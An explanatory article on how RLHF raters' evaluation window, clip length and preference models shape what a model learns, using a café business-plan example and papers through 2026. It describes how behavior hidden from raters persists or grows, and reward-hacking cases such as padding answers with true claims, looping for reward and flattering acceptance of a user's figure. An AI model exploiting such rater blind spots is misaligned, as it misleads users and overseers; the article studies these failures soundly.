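# How the part of an AI's behavior shown to raters shapes what the AI learns

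## What does a rater see, and how does the rating shape a model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its behavior. A rater looks at two things the model did and picks the better one. Many thousands of these choices are used to train a second model to predict what people will pick, and the first model then learns to produce what the second scores highly. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in September 2026) treats it as one part of *post-training*, the longer process that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

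The *rater* judging the AI's behavior may be a paid contractor, an ordinary user or another AI model. Every rater has a limited view. The *evaluation window* is everything the rater can see when judging. It covers how much of the behavior is visible, which parts, and whether the consequences are visible yet. Developers choose the window, and their choice affects what the model learns.

### One business plan, six windows

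Suppose a user wants to open a café and asks an AI assistant for help with the business plan. The assistant drafts an outline. The user then guesses that the café will sell 300 cups a day, and the assistant builds a forecast on that guess without asking where it came from. The user, now excited, asks whether to put in their savings, and the assistant replies that the numbers look strong. Finally, it writes a polished two-page summary for the bank. Along the way, it uses tools to search for local rents, finds nothing recent, and enters an old figure in the spreadsheet. Nine months later, the café sells 120 cups a day.

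| Format | What the rater sees | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | The bank summary and the request for it | The guess of 300 cups, and everything after the summary |
| Reply with its history | The summary and the three exchanges before it | What the user does next |
| Whole conversation | All four exchanges, judged once | The searches, the spreadsheet edits, the café's sales |
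| Whole agent episode | Every search, edit and message from start to finish | The café's sales |
| Segment | A short stretch, such as the edits around the rent figure | What led up to the stretch and what came of it |
| Span | One marked passage, such as the sentence on expected demand | Often nothing more of the reply, but the judgment covers only the passage |

The worst mistake in this story is the unchecked 300. A rater who sees only the bank summary has little reason to mark it down, since the summary is clear and does what the user asked. A careful rater who also sees the history can trace the number back to the second reply, where the assistant went wrong, but the rating still applies only to the fourth reply. A rater who judges the whole conversation can mark the assistant down for the number, but that single rating covers all four replies and doesn't show which one was at fault.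 Working that out is the problem of *credit assignment*.

A better second reply would have been a question about where the 300 came from. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) discusses this kind of case. Users usually want a direct answer, so a clarifying question tends to look like the weaker reply. When the assistant lacks the information to answer well, the question may be the better move, but the rater can hardly know that without seeing the user's response and how the assistant uses it. The paper also gives an example from sales, where an opening price that looks too high by itself may be sensible as part of a whole negotiation.

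There is a small hint of this problem in real ratings. *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) describes a dataset of reply pairs, ranked by a procedure that takes later dialogue into account. Two annotators judged 160 of the pairs for each of two tasks, emotional support and persuading people to donate. When they disagreed with the dataset's ranking, they had often called the pair a tie. One possible reason is that they could not foresee how the conversation would develop, though the annotation exercise did not test this.

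A rater who sees the conversation history still doesn't see what message would have followed the model's reply. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn AI by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), separates static evaluation, where the transcript is already written and the model's reply changes nothing that follows, from interactive tasks, where the next message depends on what the model just wrote. Rating a reply with its history is static in this sense.

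### How a comparison changes the model

The usual route from a judgment to a changed model runs through a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each reply has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

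If two replies have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one reply's reward is one point higher, the chance that the rater prefers it is about 73%, and if it is three points higher, about 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these chances, so rewards are meaningful only relative to each other. A rater can prefer one of two bad replies as strongly as one of two good ones.

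Nobody observes these rewards directly, so developers train a *reward model* to estimate them. In the standard design Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a reply. For every recorded comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). The loss is large when the model scores the rejected reply higher, and it shrinks as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

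The reward model then stands in for the rater. The *policy*, meaning the model in training, writes replies to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

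where "distance" is a standard measure of difference between probability distributions, the KL divergence, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It uses the recorded comparisons to raise the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, with a loss derived from the same Bradley–Terry formula.

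In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation, and the learner collects rewards over many steps. In standard RLHF, Lambert explains, the prompt comes from a dataset and the model's reply does not determine the next prompt, so one prompt and one reply make a complete *episode*. The model would receive its reward for the second reply about the café at once, and nothing that happened in the third or fourth exchange could change that reward.

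### What the rating cannot separate

Write y for everything the model does in one attempt and o(y) for the part inside the evaluation window. If the rating depends only on o(y), two behaviors that look the same to the rater get the same reward, whatever else is true of them. The consequence for training follows from a result that Lambert derives on the way to DPO. Among all possible policies, the one that best solves the objective above gives each behavior a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). Apply this to two behaviors, a and b, and divide:

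odds of a against b after training = odds before training × e^((r(o(a)) − r(o(b)))/β)

When a and b look alike, the exponent is zero and the odds don't change. Suppose the assistant sometimes checks a sales figure before writing the forecast and sometimes doesn't, but the finished page reads the same either way. Training on ratings of the page then doesn't favor checking. If the unchecked version reads a little better, perhaps because it hedges less, training favors skipping the check. With β at 0.5 and a lead of one reward point, the odds of the unchecked version rise by a factor of about 7.4, which takes it from 5% of attempts to 28%.

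That is a statement about an ideal endpoint. Evidence from an actual training program comes from the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model that the company Reflection released in November 2026. The team borrowed an equation from population genetics to forecast how common a behavior will become during reinforcement learning:

rate of change of log-odds ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

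Here π is the share of attempts that show the behavior, κη is a learning constant for the training recipe, and g is the behavior's reward advantage over the alternatives, in standard deviations. A behavior becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. If g is near zero, the behavior stays at the frequency it had before reinforcement learning began. Because of the factor π(1 − π), rare behaviors spread slowly at first. At a 1% share, the log-odds move about 25 times more slowly than at a 50% share.

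The team fitted the constant on a single run, and a companion equation then predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler benchmark. For misbehaviors, the team reports only that it could forecast whether a given reward function would amplify or suppress them. These results come from one company's training recipe, but they fit the algebra. A fault that no rater sees grows if it makes the visible part look better, and otherwise it tends to stay at whatever level earlier training left it. A later section covers the formal theory of hidden behavior.

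Two things weaken the result in practice. First, a rating is rarely the only signal. In Beam's training on professional office work, one judge checked the finished document or spreadsheet against a list of criteria, and a second judge looked for shortcuts, such as unsupported claims, and gave zero reward when it detected one. A model that passed off an old rent figure as current could get past the first judge and still lose its reward. Second, developers filter the example answers that a model imitates before reinforcement learning starts, which changes the odds that the ratings later don't affect.

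The second is generalization. The formula treats each behavior as separately adjustable, but a neural network uses the same parameters to produce the café forecast, the medical answer and the computer code. If a checker punishes invented numbers in mathematics problems, some of the resulting care may carry over to sales forecasts that nobody checks. Flattery learned in casual chat may carry over too. Which of these happens, and how strongly, can't be worked out from the formula and has to be tested by experiment.

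### More context can mean several things

People who say that raters need more context may mean different things. One change is to show more behavior, such as four replies instead of one. Another is to show different parts of the same behavior. An AI agent that spends an hour on the café plan produces actions, written reasoning and a closing report. A rater who reads the report has an account of the whole hour but may not have seen any of the work itself. A third change is to wait for the outcome before rating, because even a rater with the complete record of the episode cannot know that day whether the café will sell 120 cups or 300.

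The *training horizon* is how long after an action a reward can come and still be credited to that action. The learning algorithm sets it, so it is separate from how much the rater sees. A rater may read all four exchanges while training credits only the last reply with the result, which gives a long window and a short horizon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), from which much of modern RLHF descends, combined a short window with a long horizon. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The reward model learned to assign a reward to each moment so that the sums over the clips predicted the contractors' choices. The policy then learned to maximize the sum of predicted rewards over its whole trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions in an attempt. So showing raters more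 does not by itself make a model plan further ahead, and a model can learn to plan far ahead from judgments of very short clips.

The question raters are asked can also affect their ratings, even when they see the same part of the AI's behavior. In the donation task above, the better reply was defined as the one that made the other person more willing to give. A rater asked which reply was more honest might have picked the other one. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset called MultiPref, whose raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and also gave an overall preference and marked how strong it was. For the bank summary, a rater's answers to these questions could easily differ.

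Ratings are meant to shape what are often called the model's values. Here, *values* means tendencies that persist in new situations, which researchers measure by behavior. If ratings of business advice teach an assistant to accept a hopeful sales figure, and it then accepts a patient's hopeful guess about a drug dose, the tendency has persisted. If it flatters only café owners, it has learned something narrower. A company's written principles set a target for the model's behavior but don't measure it. Beam's developers rank safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant first, then accuracy and instruction-following, then helpfulness. How closely a model matches such a ranking depends on how often it behaves accordingly, and Lambert notes that outsiders have few tools for checking whether finished models behave as the instructions to raters intended.

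### What developers use in 2025 and 2026

In chat, raters still normally judge a reply in the context of the conversation before it. According to Lambert, developers usually collect a preference only on the final turn. Sometimes they collect one at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents in detail a dataset of 40,476 comparisons built at the chip company NVIDIA. The comparisons included an average of 3.5 turns of context, but raters judged only the last assistant reply. Three to five people rated each pair. They chose among six degrees of preference or declared neither reply valid, and justified the choice in a sentence or two. The instructions varied by subject. Raters of code checked that it had adequate comments and followed accepted style, while raters of conversations in languages other than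 English penalized answers in the wrong language. Raters could search the web but not consult a language model.

The user messages in that dataset came from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid using ChatGPT's output, the team had other models rewrite the assistant's turns, and raters saw only the rewritten versions. A user's follow-up message therefore reacts to a reply that the rater never saw. The rater can learn the topic from the history, but it is poor evidence of how the user would have reacted to the replies on the rater's screen.

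Some datasets include more than one kind of judgment, such as *InterMT* (2025), which has human preferences about both individual turns and whole conversations that mix text and images. Others use AI raters instead of humans. According to *AIR* (2025), UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four replies each, and GPT-4 scored every reply for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisier but less biased than AI judgments. In a few recent cases, nobody judges the replies. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the "chosen" reply from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model of the same family, using the difference in size in place of a rater's preference.

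Work on agents has taken a different approach. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, uses a ready-made reward model for its RLHF stage and leaves agent prompts out of that stage because the reward model could not reliably judge whether a reply met complex constraints. *Thomson* (2026) describes a fragment-based method for research agents that splits finished trajectories at pivotal decision points and pairs a better continuation with a worse one at each, keeping the earlier steps as context. For example, the preferred continuation might call a search tool before answering, while the rejected one makes up a source.

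Beam's developers mostly scored each attempt as a whole. On the office tasks, a submission earned 1 if its rubric score cleared a threshold and 0 otherwise. On the general tool-use tasks, the model earned a reward only if it passed every criterion. Many of the tool-use tasks included a simulated user who answered the model's questions. Episodes with a simulated user averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls, and each episode received a single pass or fail.

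## What do short fragments of behavior teach a reward model?

A single pass or fail for an episode with 30 tool calls doesn't show which calls mattered. In the method that Christiano and colleagues made practical in 2017, raters instead compare clips of behavior that last a second or two. Much of the later work on these comparisons has used robots and small grid maps. A rater can judge a clip by what happened in it or by where things seem to be heading, and the reward model learns something different in each case.

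### Why clips of one or two seconds?

The contractors read a short description of a task and then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. They could pick a clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, although the policy was trained without access to the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons, results on seven Atari games were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

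Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories. By switching to short clips, Christiano's team collected about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Showing single frames instead would have saved little more time, since people compared short clips nearly as fast as still images. When the team reran the robotics tasks with one-frame segments, performance fell so much that matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons.

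In that rerun, a program replaced the human rater and always picked the segment that had earned more true reward, so the damage can't have come from people misreading a still image. Presumably one frame contains less reward to compare. Separately, human raters took a while to work out what they were looking at in very short clips. Past a certain length, rating time grew roughly in line with clip length, and the team chose the shortest length at which this held.

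Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. A rater gives one answer per clip, whatever its length, so cutting the same 50 frames into more clips produces more answers. Shorter clips therefore make better use of a rater's time until they become too short to follow. In the game Q*bert, the policy trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and the team suspected this was because short clips of the game were confusing.

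In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, a policy trained on human raters' choices did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. A learner that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. The raters tended to favor any progress toward passing, so they seem to have given credit for reward that had not arrived yet.

### Two ways to score a clip

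The formula that Christiano's team used does not include such credit. It assumes that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside each clip, and uses the difference in the Bradley–Terry model. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge *regret*, how far the behavior in the clip falls short of the best behavior available at the time.

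To define regret, write V*(s) for the most total reward that anyone could still collect starting from situation s. If chance plays no part,

regret = V*(start) − (reward in the clip + V*(end))

A clip of perfect play has zero regret, and every mistake adds to the total.

In the paper's example, two cars are moving fast near a brick wall. Car A starts out safe and drives at the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. Car B starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The paper gives no values for V*, so the numbers here are illustrative.

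| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| V* at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Reward in the clip | 0 | −1 |
| V* at the end | −50 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Regret | 0 − (0 − 50) = 50 | −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return prefer Car A about 73% of the time, because nothing bad has happened to it yet. Those who judge by regret choose Car B almost every time, because its driver did as well as anyone could have from that starting position.

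The disagreement between the two models depends on where the segments end. If two segments start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, and chance plays no part, the V* terms cancel and the models make identical predictions. The choice of model therefore matters most when the segments end before the consequences of the behavior appear.

Luck can also raise a clip's partial return. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket and winning has a high partial return, although buying the ticket was a bad decision. To account for luck, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over all the steps in a clip, where Q*(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible from then on. Under this definition, buying the ticket has the same regret whether it wins or loses.

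Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either 11 or −10 with equal odds. The gamble is better, with an average reward of +0.5. If the win gives only 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, a rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss third, so the reward model can't learn from these choices whether to gamble. Somewhat inconsistent raters would help, because the reward model can estimate how large a difference is from how often people disagree about it. A rater who judges by regret ranks both gambling clips above the safe one in the first case and below it in the second.

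### What people judged in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested which description fits people better by teaching workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a simple game in which a van moves around a 10-by-10 map. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each step takes away a point or two depending on the road, and coins and roadblocks change the score slightly. The researchers explained the points as dollars, let people play, and then asked each of them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. They dropped anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

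Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. The average loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with partial return, compared with 0.69 for coin-flipping (lower is better). This means the regret model typically gave about a 57% probability to the choice a person made, and the partial-return model about 54%. The difference was real but modest, and both models left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. In a second, more direct test, among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment whose situation had improved more from start to end, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

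The team then trained policies on the human choices. With large sets of comparisons, both models produced near-optimal driving. With smaller sets, the regret model did so more often. The partial return model had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had collected a second batch of choices solely to help it. Without that batch, it produced policies that did worse than moving at random.

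Partial return has a weakness that can cause failures this bad. Suppose the reward is -1 for every step until the van arrives. Now add 2 to the reward for each step, making it +1. For any two clips of equal length, both sums rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices don't change. The best policy, however, changes from driving straight to the destination to never arriving. Clip comparisons can't distinguish these two reward functions if raters judge by partial return, but they can if raters judge by regret, because the addition changes which actions are best. Christiano's team avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, though their stated reason was that the moment an episode ends can reveal information about the task.

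These results have limited generality because the map was small and the subjects had just learned the exact value of everything on it. However, the researchers designed the map so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route. This makes the success of regret more impressive, because the theory assumes that raters can recognize the best behavior.

### When the reward model learns something else

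Most developers still use the partial-return formula. If people judge by regret, a reward model trained with this formula learns each step's *advantage* instead of its reward. The advantage is Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for every other. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) works out what happens when a developer treats advantages as rewards.

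With exact advantages, the best policies are the same as under the true reward. The best action always scores zero and everything else scores below zero, so the highest possible total is zero, and the only way to reach it is to take a best action at every step. Learning is also faster, because each action's score immediately reflects how good the action was, before its later results are known. This may explain why the standard method has worked so well despite its doubtful assumption about people.

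Real reward models contain errors, and small ones can add up. If the best action in some situations scores slightly above zero, a loop (a path that returns to its starting point) may have a positive total. A policy can then circle forever and collect unlimited reward. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will end the task as soon as it can, even when it should continue. The researchers compared this use of advantages as rewards with simply picking the action with the highest learned advantage. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid maps, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. The researchers reduced the errors by adding steps worth zero after the end of each task, which gave the reward model a fixed reference point.

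### The rater's own guess about the future

Regret assumes that raters know how the best possible play would continue. Often they don't, and people want help from AI partly for that reason. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replaced the true V* with whatever the rater happens to believe. In their model, a clip's score is its *bootstrapped return*:

reward in the clip + V(end)

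where V(end) is the rater's own estimate of what comes next, right or wrong. For the two cars, a well-informed rater gets −50 for Car A and −1 for Car B, and so picks Car B as before. Unlike regret, this score gives no allowance for a bad starting position. A third car that starts safe, stays safe and earns nothing would tie with Car B on regret but beat it by a point on bootstrapped return.

A rater's mistaken belief can end up in the reward. Suppose the brick wall is really an automatic gate painted to look like brick. Car A would pass through safely, but the rater expects a crash and marks it down. A reward model that assumes partial return attributes the low rating only to the steps inside the clip, so it gives driving toward the gate a large negative reward. The policy then learns to avoid a gate that it should drive through. The rater's goal of avoiding crashes was sound, but the reward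 model treated their mistake about the gate as a preference against driving there.

Assuming that raters judge clips by regret doesn't fix this. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, a robot looks for treasure on a grid, and the rater mistakenly believes that leaving by the left edge brings the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. The rater therefore prefers clips in which the robot moves left. A learning algorithm that models the edge as solid, and assumes that the rater knows it is, can fit those choices only with a large reward at the left edge, so the robot ends up pushing against the wall there.

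They fix this by fitting two functions to the choices, one for the reward of each step and one for the rater's expectations at the end of the clip. The second function then absorbs the mistaken hope of a shortcut, and the robot trains only on the first. They prove that this separation works under certain assumptions, and they tested it with two simulated raters on a 5-by-5 grid. Both raters wanted the robot in the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. Their choices differed, but the method recovered the same reward from both, although it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range. Learning was slower when a rater's expectations had more influence on the choices. It was faster when the comparisons used only clips that end in the same situation, because the expectations then cancel out.

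All of this is theory and simulation, with no human subjects. The Enduro raters and the delivery game are better evidence that real people look ahead than the finding Marklund and Van Roy cite from the 2017 work. In that work, a learned reward slightly outperformed the true one, perhaps because it gave credit to behavior that usually leads to reward. The finding came from the program that compared only the rewards inside each clip, so it can't show human foresight.

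Even when raters accurately predict what follows a clip, their preferences can mislead a reward model that assumes they judge by partial return. Suppose one action earns 0 and by chance ends in a promising state worth 1, while another earns 0.5 and by chance ends in a bad state worth −1. Adding these values gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so raters prefer the first clip. If the dataset contains enough such pairs, the reward model ranks the first action higher even though its reward is lower. What the model learns then depends partly on which fragments the developer chose to show.

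### Can raters adapt to the algorithm?

If the formula doesn't fit the raters, developers can also try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Some people saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others took lessons in calculating one of the two. For a third set of groups, the researchers changed only the question, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" to steer people toward partial return, or which path "reflects better decision-making" to steer them toward regret.

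| Intervention | Steering toward partial return | Steering toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | Choices fit the model better; better policies | Choices fit the model better; better policies |
| Lessons, same game | Choices fit better; worse policies | Choices fit better; better policies |
| Lessons, then a new game | Choices fit better; better policies | No change in fit; better policies |
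| Reworded question | Slightly better fit; better policies | No clear change in fit; better policies |

The on-screen scores are only a proof of concept, because calculating them requires the true reward, which is what developers are trying to learn. Lessons and rewording are practical, but those groups had only nine or ten people each. Learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game seems to have tired people out, and they reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group did. The regret group also had less room to improve, because people with no special training already fit the regret model more closely than people trained in partial return fit the partial-return model.

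In a variant of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the researchers asked people which path they would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where each path led. The answers moved significantly toward regret, the measure of decision quality, which the researchers had not been targeting. So the wording of a question can change what a reward model learns, but developers can't assume the change will be the one they intended.

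### Learning from segments without a reward model

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) presents a method that leaves out the reward model. The current policy attempts a task several times. These attempts are cut into segments and paired at random, and several raters judge each pair. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the share of votes into an estimate of how much better one segment is than the other. The algorithm uses these estimates directly to make the actions in the better segments more likely, within limits that keep each update small.

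Their model of the rater falls between the earlier ones. In it, raters score a clip by its reward plus a rough guess of how things will go if *this* policy continues. This requires less of raters than regret does, because they can extrapolate from the behavior on the screen without knowing what ideal behavior would look like.

The paper also gives a mathematical form to the trade-off over clip length that Christiano's team had noticed. With high probability, the error in estimating how good the policy is stays below

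(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here L is the length of a segment, N is the total number of steps that raters have time to view, and ν is the largest possible error in their guesses about the future. The discount factor γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Longer segments increase the first term because raters view fewer of them, but reduce the second because the guesses concern a later, more heavily discounted future. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by about 3.2 and cuts the second by about 36%. Longer segments are therefore worth using only when the developer can collect a lot of ratings. On a simulated running robot, the best segment length did increase with the amount of rating available.

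On three simulated robots, at the longest time horizon tested, SP3O with a suitable segment length beat three methods that compare whole trajectories. The raters were simulated too, and they had a large advantage over people. A person who sees only the clip has to guess how the rest of the attempt will go, but the simulated raters used the reward that the policy actually collected afterward.

### From clips to chat replies

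In ordinary RLHF for chat, the segment is a single reply, so its partial return is the reward for that reply. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that comparisons between single replies contain no information about how much later turns should count. Standard RLHF gives later turns no weight because it treats each reply as a separate episode.

Under an interpretation Knox and colleagues offered in a 2023 paper, this need not produce a shortsighted assistant. If raters judge a reply by its advantage, they already account for the future, and choosing the highest-rated reply at each turn is the best policy for the whole conversation. When the café owner guesses 300 cups a day, a rater who realizes that a question about the number will lead to a sounder plan prefers the question, and training on that one reply teaches the assistant to ask. A rater who wants the most useful text right now prefers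 the forecast, and the same training code teaches the assistant to accept the number.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues remark that most language-model training deals with single-step decisions, where the differences between the preference models largely disappear. This is true of the algorithm, but what the assistant learns still depends on which kind of judgment the raters made. None of these studies had people compare pieces of conversation to find out which kind they make. A direct test would use pairs of replies that look equally helpful but lead to different conversations, and check whether raters favor the reply that leads to the better conversation.

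Chat raters may well do worse than the players of the delivery game, who knew what every square was worth. Nobody can say what the best possible conversation about a café would achieve, so raters can't estimate V*. SP3O's model of the rater is more plausible because it only requires them to guess how this particular assistant will continue. Someone who has watched it accept 300 cups without comment can reasonably expect it to accept the next optimistic figure too.

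Assmus and colleagues tested their method, SP3O, on a language model, GPT-J 6B, to make its output less toxic. They split its answers into sentences and paired the sentences at random, and a toxicity classifier picked the less toxic sentence in each pair. SP3O did better than a version of DPO that collects comparisons during training, and about as well as the third method they tested. With longer answers, SP3O learned faster while the other two slowed down. But toxicity is an easy case for short fragments, since an insult is usually visible in the sentence that contains it. No person judged the sentences, and the classifier didn't predict what would follow them. The café's sales forecast is a harder case, because each sentence can read well even though the underlying number is wrong.

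Simple arithmetic shows that one warning from the grid maps also applies to chat. Suppose a developer adds up the scores from a reward model trained on comparisons of single replies to get a total for each conversation. If a typical reply scores +1, eight replies score twice as much as four, and the assistant gains by keeping the user talking. If the developer subtracts 2 from every score, a typical reply scores −1, and the assistant gains by ending the conversation early. Both versions fit the raters' choices equally well.

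## When does judging parts of an answer help?

Many factual mistakes and most insults are contained in a single sentence. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model asked to name the three most common gases in the Earth's atmosphere. Its answer has four sentences, and only the last is false (the third gas is argon).

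| What the sentence claims | One score for the answer | A score for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The atmosphere is a layer of gases held by gravity | −1 | +1 |
| Nitrogen is the most common gas | −1 | +1 |
| Oxygen comes second | −1 | +1 |
| Carbon dioxide comes third | −1 | −1 |

If the answer gets one score, common training algorithms apply it to every word, so a low score makes the three true sentences less likely along with the false one. The model can still learn which sentence is wrong, because the sentences about nitrogen and oxygen also appear in good answers, so the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. But this takes many attempts, especially when the answer is long. Scoring each sentence solves this credit assignment problem directly, at least for errors that can be traced to particular sentences.

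### Three kinds of error, three rewards

Wu's team asked workers to mark errors in a model's answers, using Wikipedia passages as the reference. A separate reward model then learned to detect each kind of error. The one for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text scored stretches between commas or semicolons. The one for false or unverifiable facts scored sentences, and the one for missing information scored the whole answer. The policy maximized

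w₁ × (sum of relevance scores) + w₂ × (sum of fact scores) + w₃ × (completeness score)

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each score arrived at the end of the stretch of text it covered.

Workers spent about six minutes per question whether they marked and corrected the errors in one answer or gave ordinary preferences by comparing all six pairings of four answers. Two workers agreed on 83% of the short stretches for relevance, 92% of the sentences for facts, and 85% of the answers for completeness. The team reports that this was better than agreement on whole-answer comparisons, and credits the more concrete definitions. Some of this agreement could be chance. About 75% of the answers lacked something, so two workers who labeled at random at that rate would agree on completeness about 63% of the time. Workers also rarely agreed on exactly where an error began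 and ended, which is why the rewards covered whole sentences and clauses.

The cleanest training result comes from a separate experiment on toxicity with GPT-2, an early language model. The same classifier scored either the finished text or the text so far after each sentence. In the second case, the reward for each sentence was the drop in toxicity it caused. Those drops add up to the whole-text score, apart from a constant, so the main difference was when the model received the reward. With one reward at the end, the model's toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130. With a reward after each sentence, it fell faster and reached 0.081.

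On the question-answering task, training on fine-grained rewards produced fewer errors of fact and relevance than training on preferences did. Compared with the starting model, preference training also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance and repetition. When workers compared overall quality on 200 questions, they preferred the fine-grained model's answer 61 times and the preference-trained model's 49 times, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so although fine-grained rewards clearly reduced the errors they targeted, there is only weak evidence that people liked the answers more.

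The three rewards also counterbalanced one another. When the team removed the relevance reward, answers grew about 76% longer because the model copied whole passages. When it removed the fact reward, the model answered more directly but made more things up. A developer who scores parts of an answer therefore has to choose the weights well, and any type of error that isn't scored won't affect the reward.

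### Turning marks into better answers

A model can also use annotators' marks to rewrite an answer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed annotators two long answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The annotators highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then picked the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer and only 0.5 liked ones. The same Llama model then fixed the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right. Each revised version became the "chosen" answer in a training pair, and the version before it became the "rejected" one. This produced 1,303 pairs from 277 answers.

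The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, compared with 419 for only picking the better one. In a blind ranking, the model trained on the step-by-step edits had an Elo score of 1634, compared with 1465 for the model trained on ordinary A/B preferences. With that 169-point gap, the first model would be expected to win about 73% of comparisons between the two. However, the test used only 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

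In the same study, a model trained only on ordinary whole-answer comparisons, each pairing the original answer with the final rewrite, scored 1612, statistically indistinguishable from 1634. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a better answer to learn from, and little from telling the training algorithm which passages made it better. The study had no condition in which the model rewrote its answers without any human marks, so we can't tell how much the marks contributed.

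Agreement between annotators on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. The team points out that annotators didn't have to mark every flaw, so leaving a span unmarked doesn't mean they approved of it. That is a reasonable defense when the marks guide a rewrite, but incomplete marking would be a problem for a reward model that learned to treat every unmarked sentence as good.

### When partial credit backfires

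A developer can also check each claim in an answer and reward the share that is true, but this encourages padding. An answer with 8 true claims out of 10 scores 0.8, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.9. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in experiments at Meta, rewarding only the share of true claims made answers shorter and less detailed, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Rewarding detail as well let the model earn reward for correct facts that didn't answer the question. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

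Their solution adds a judgment of the whole answer. With F true claims out of T, the reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

where λ and μ set the weights. The share of false claims fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, and answers contained 23% more correct facts, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

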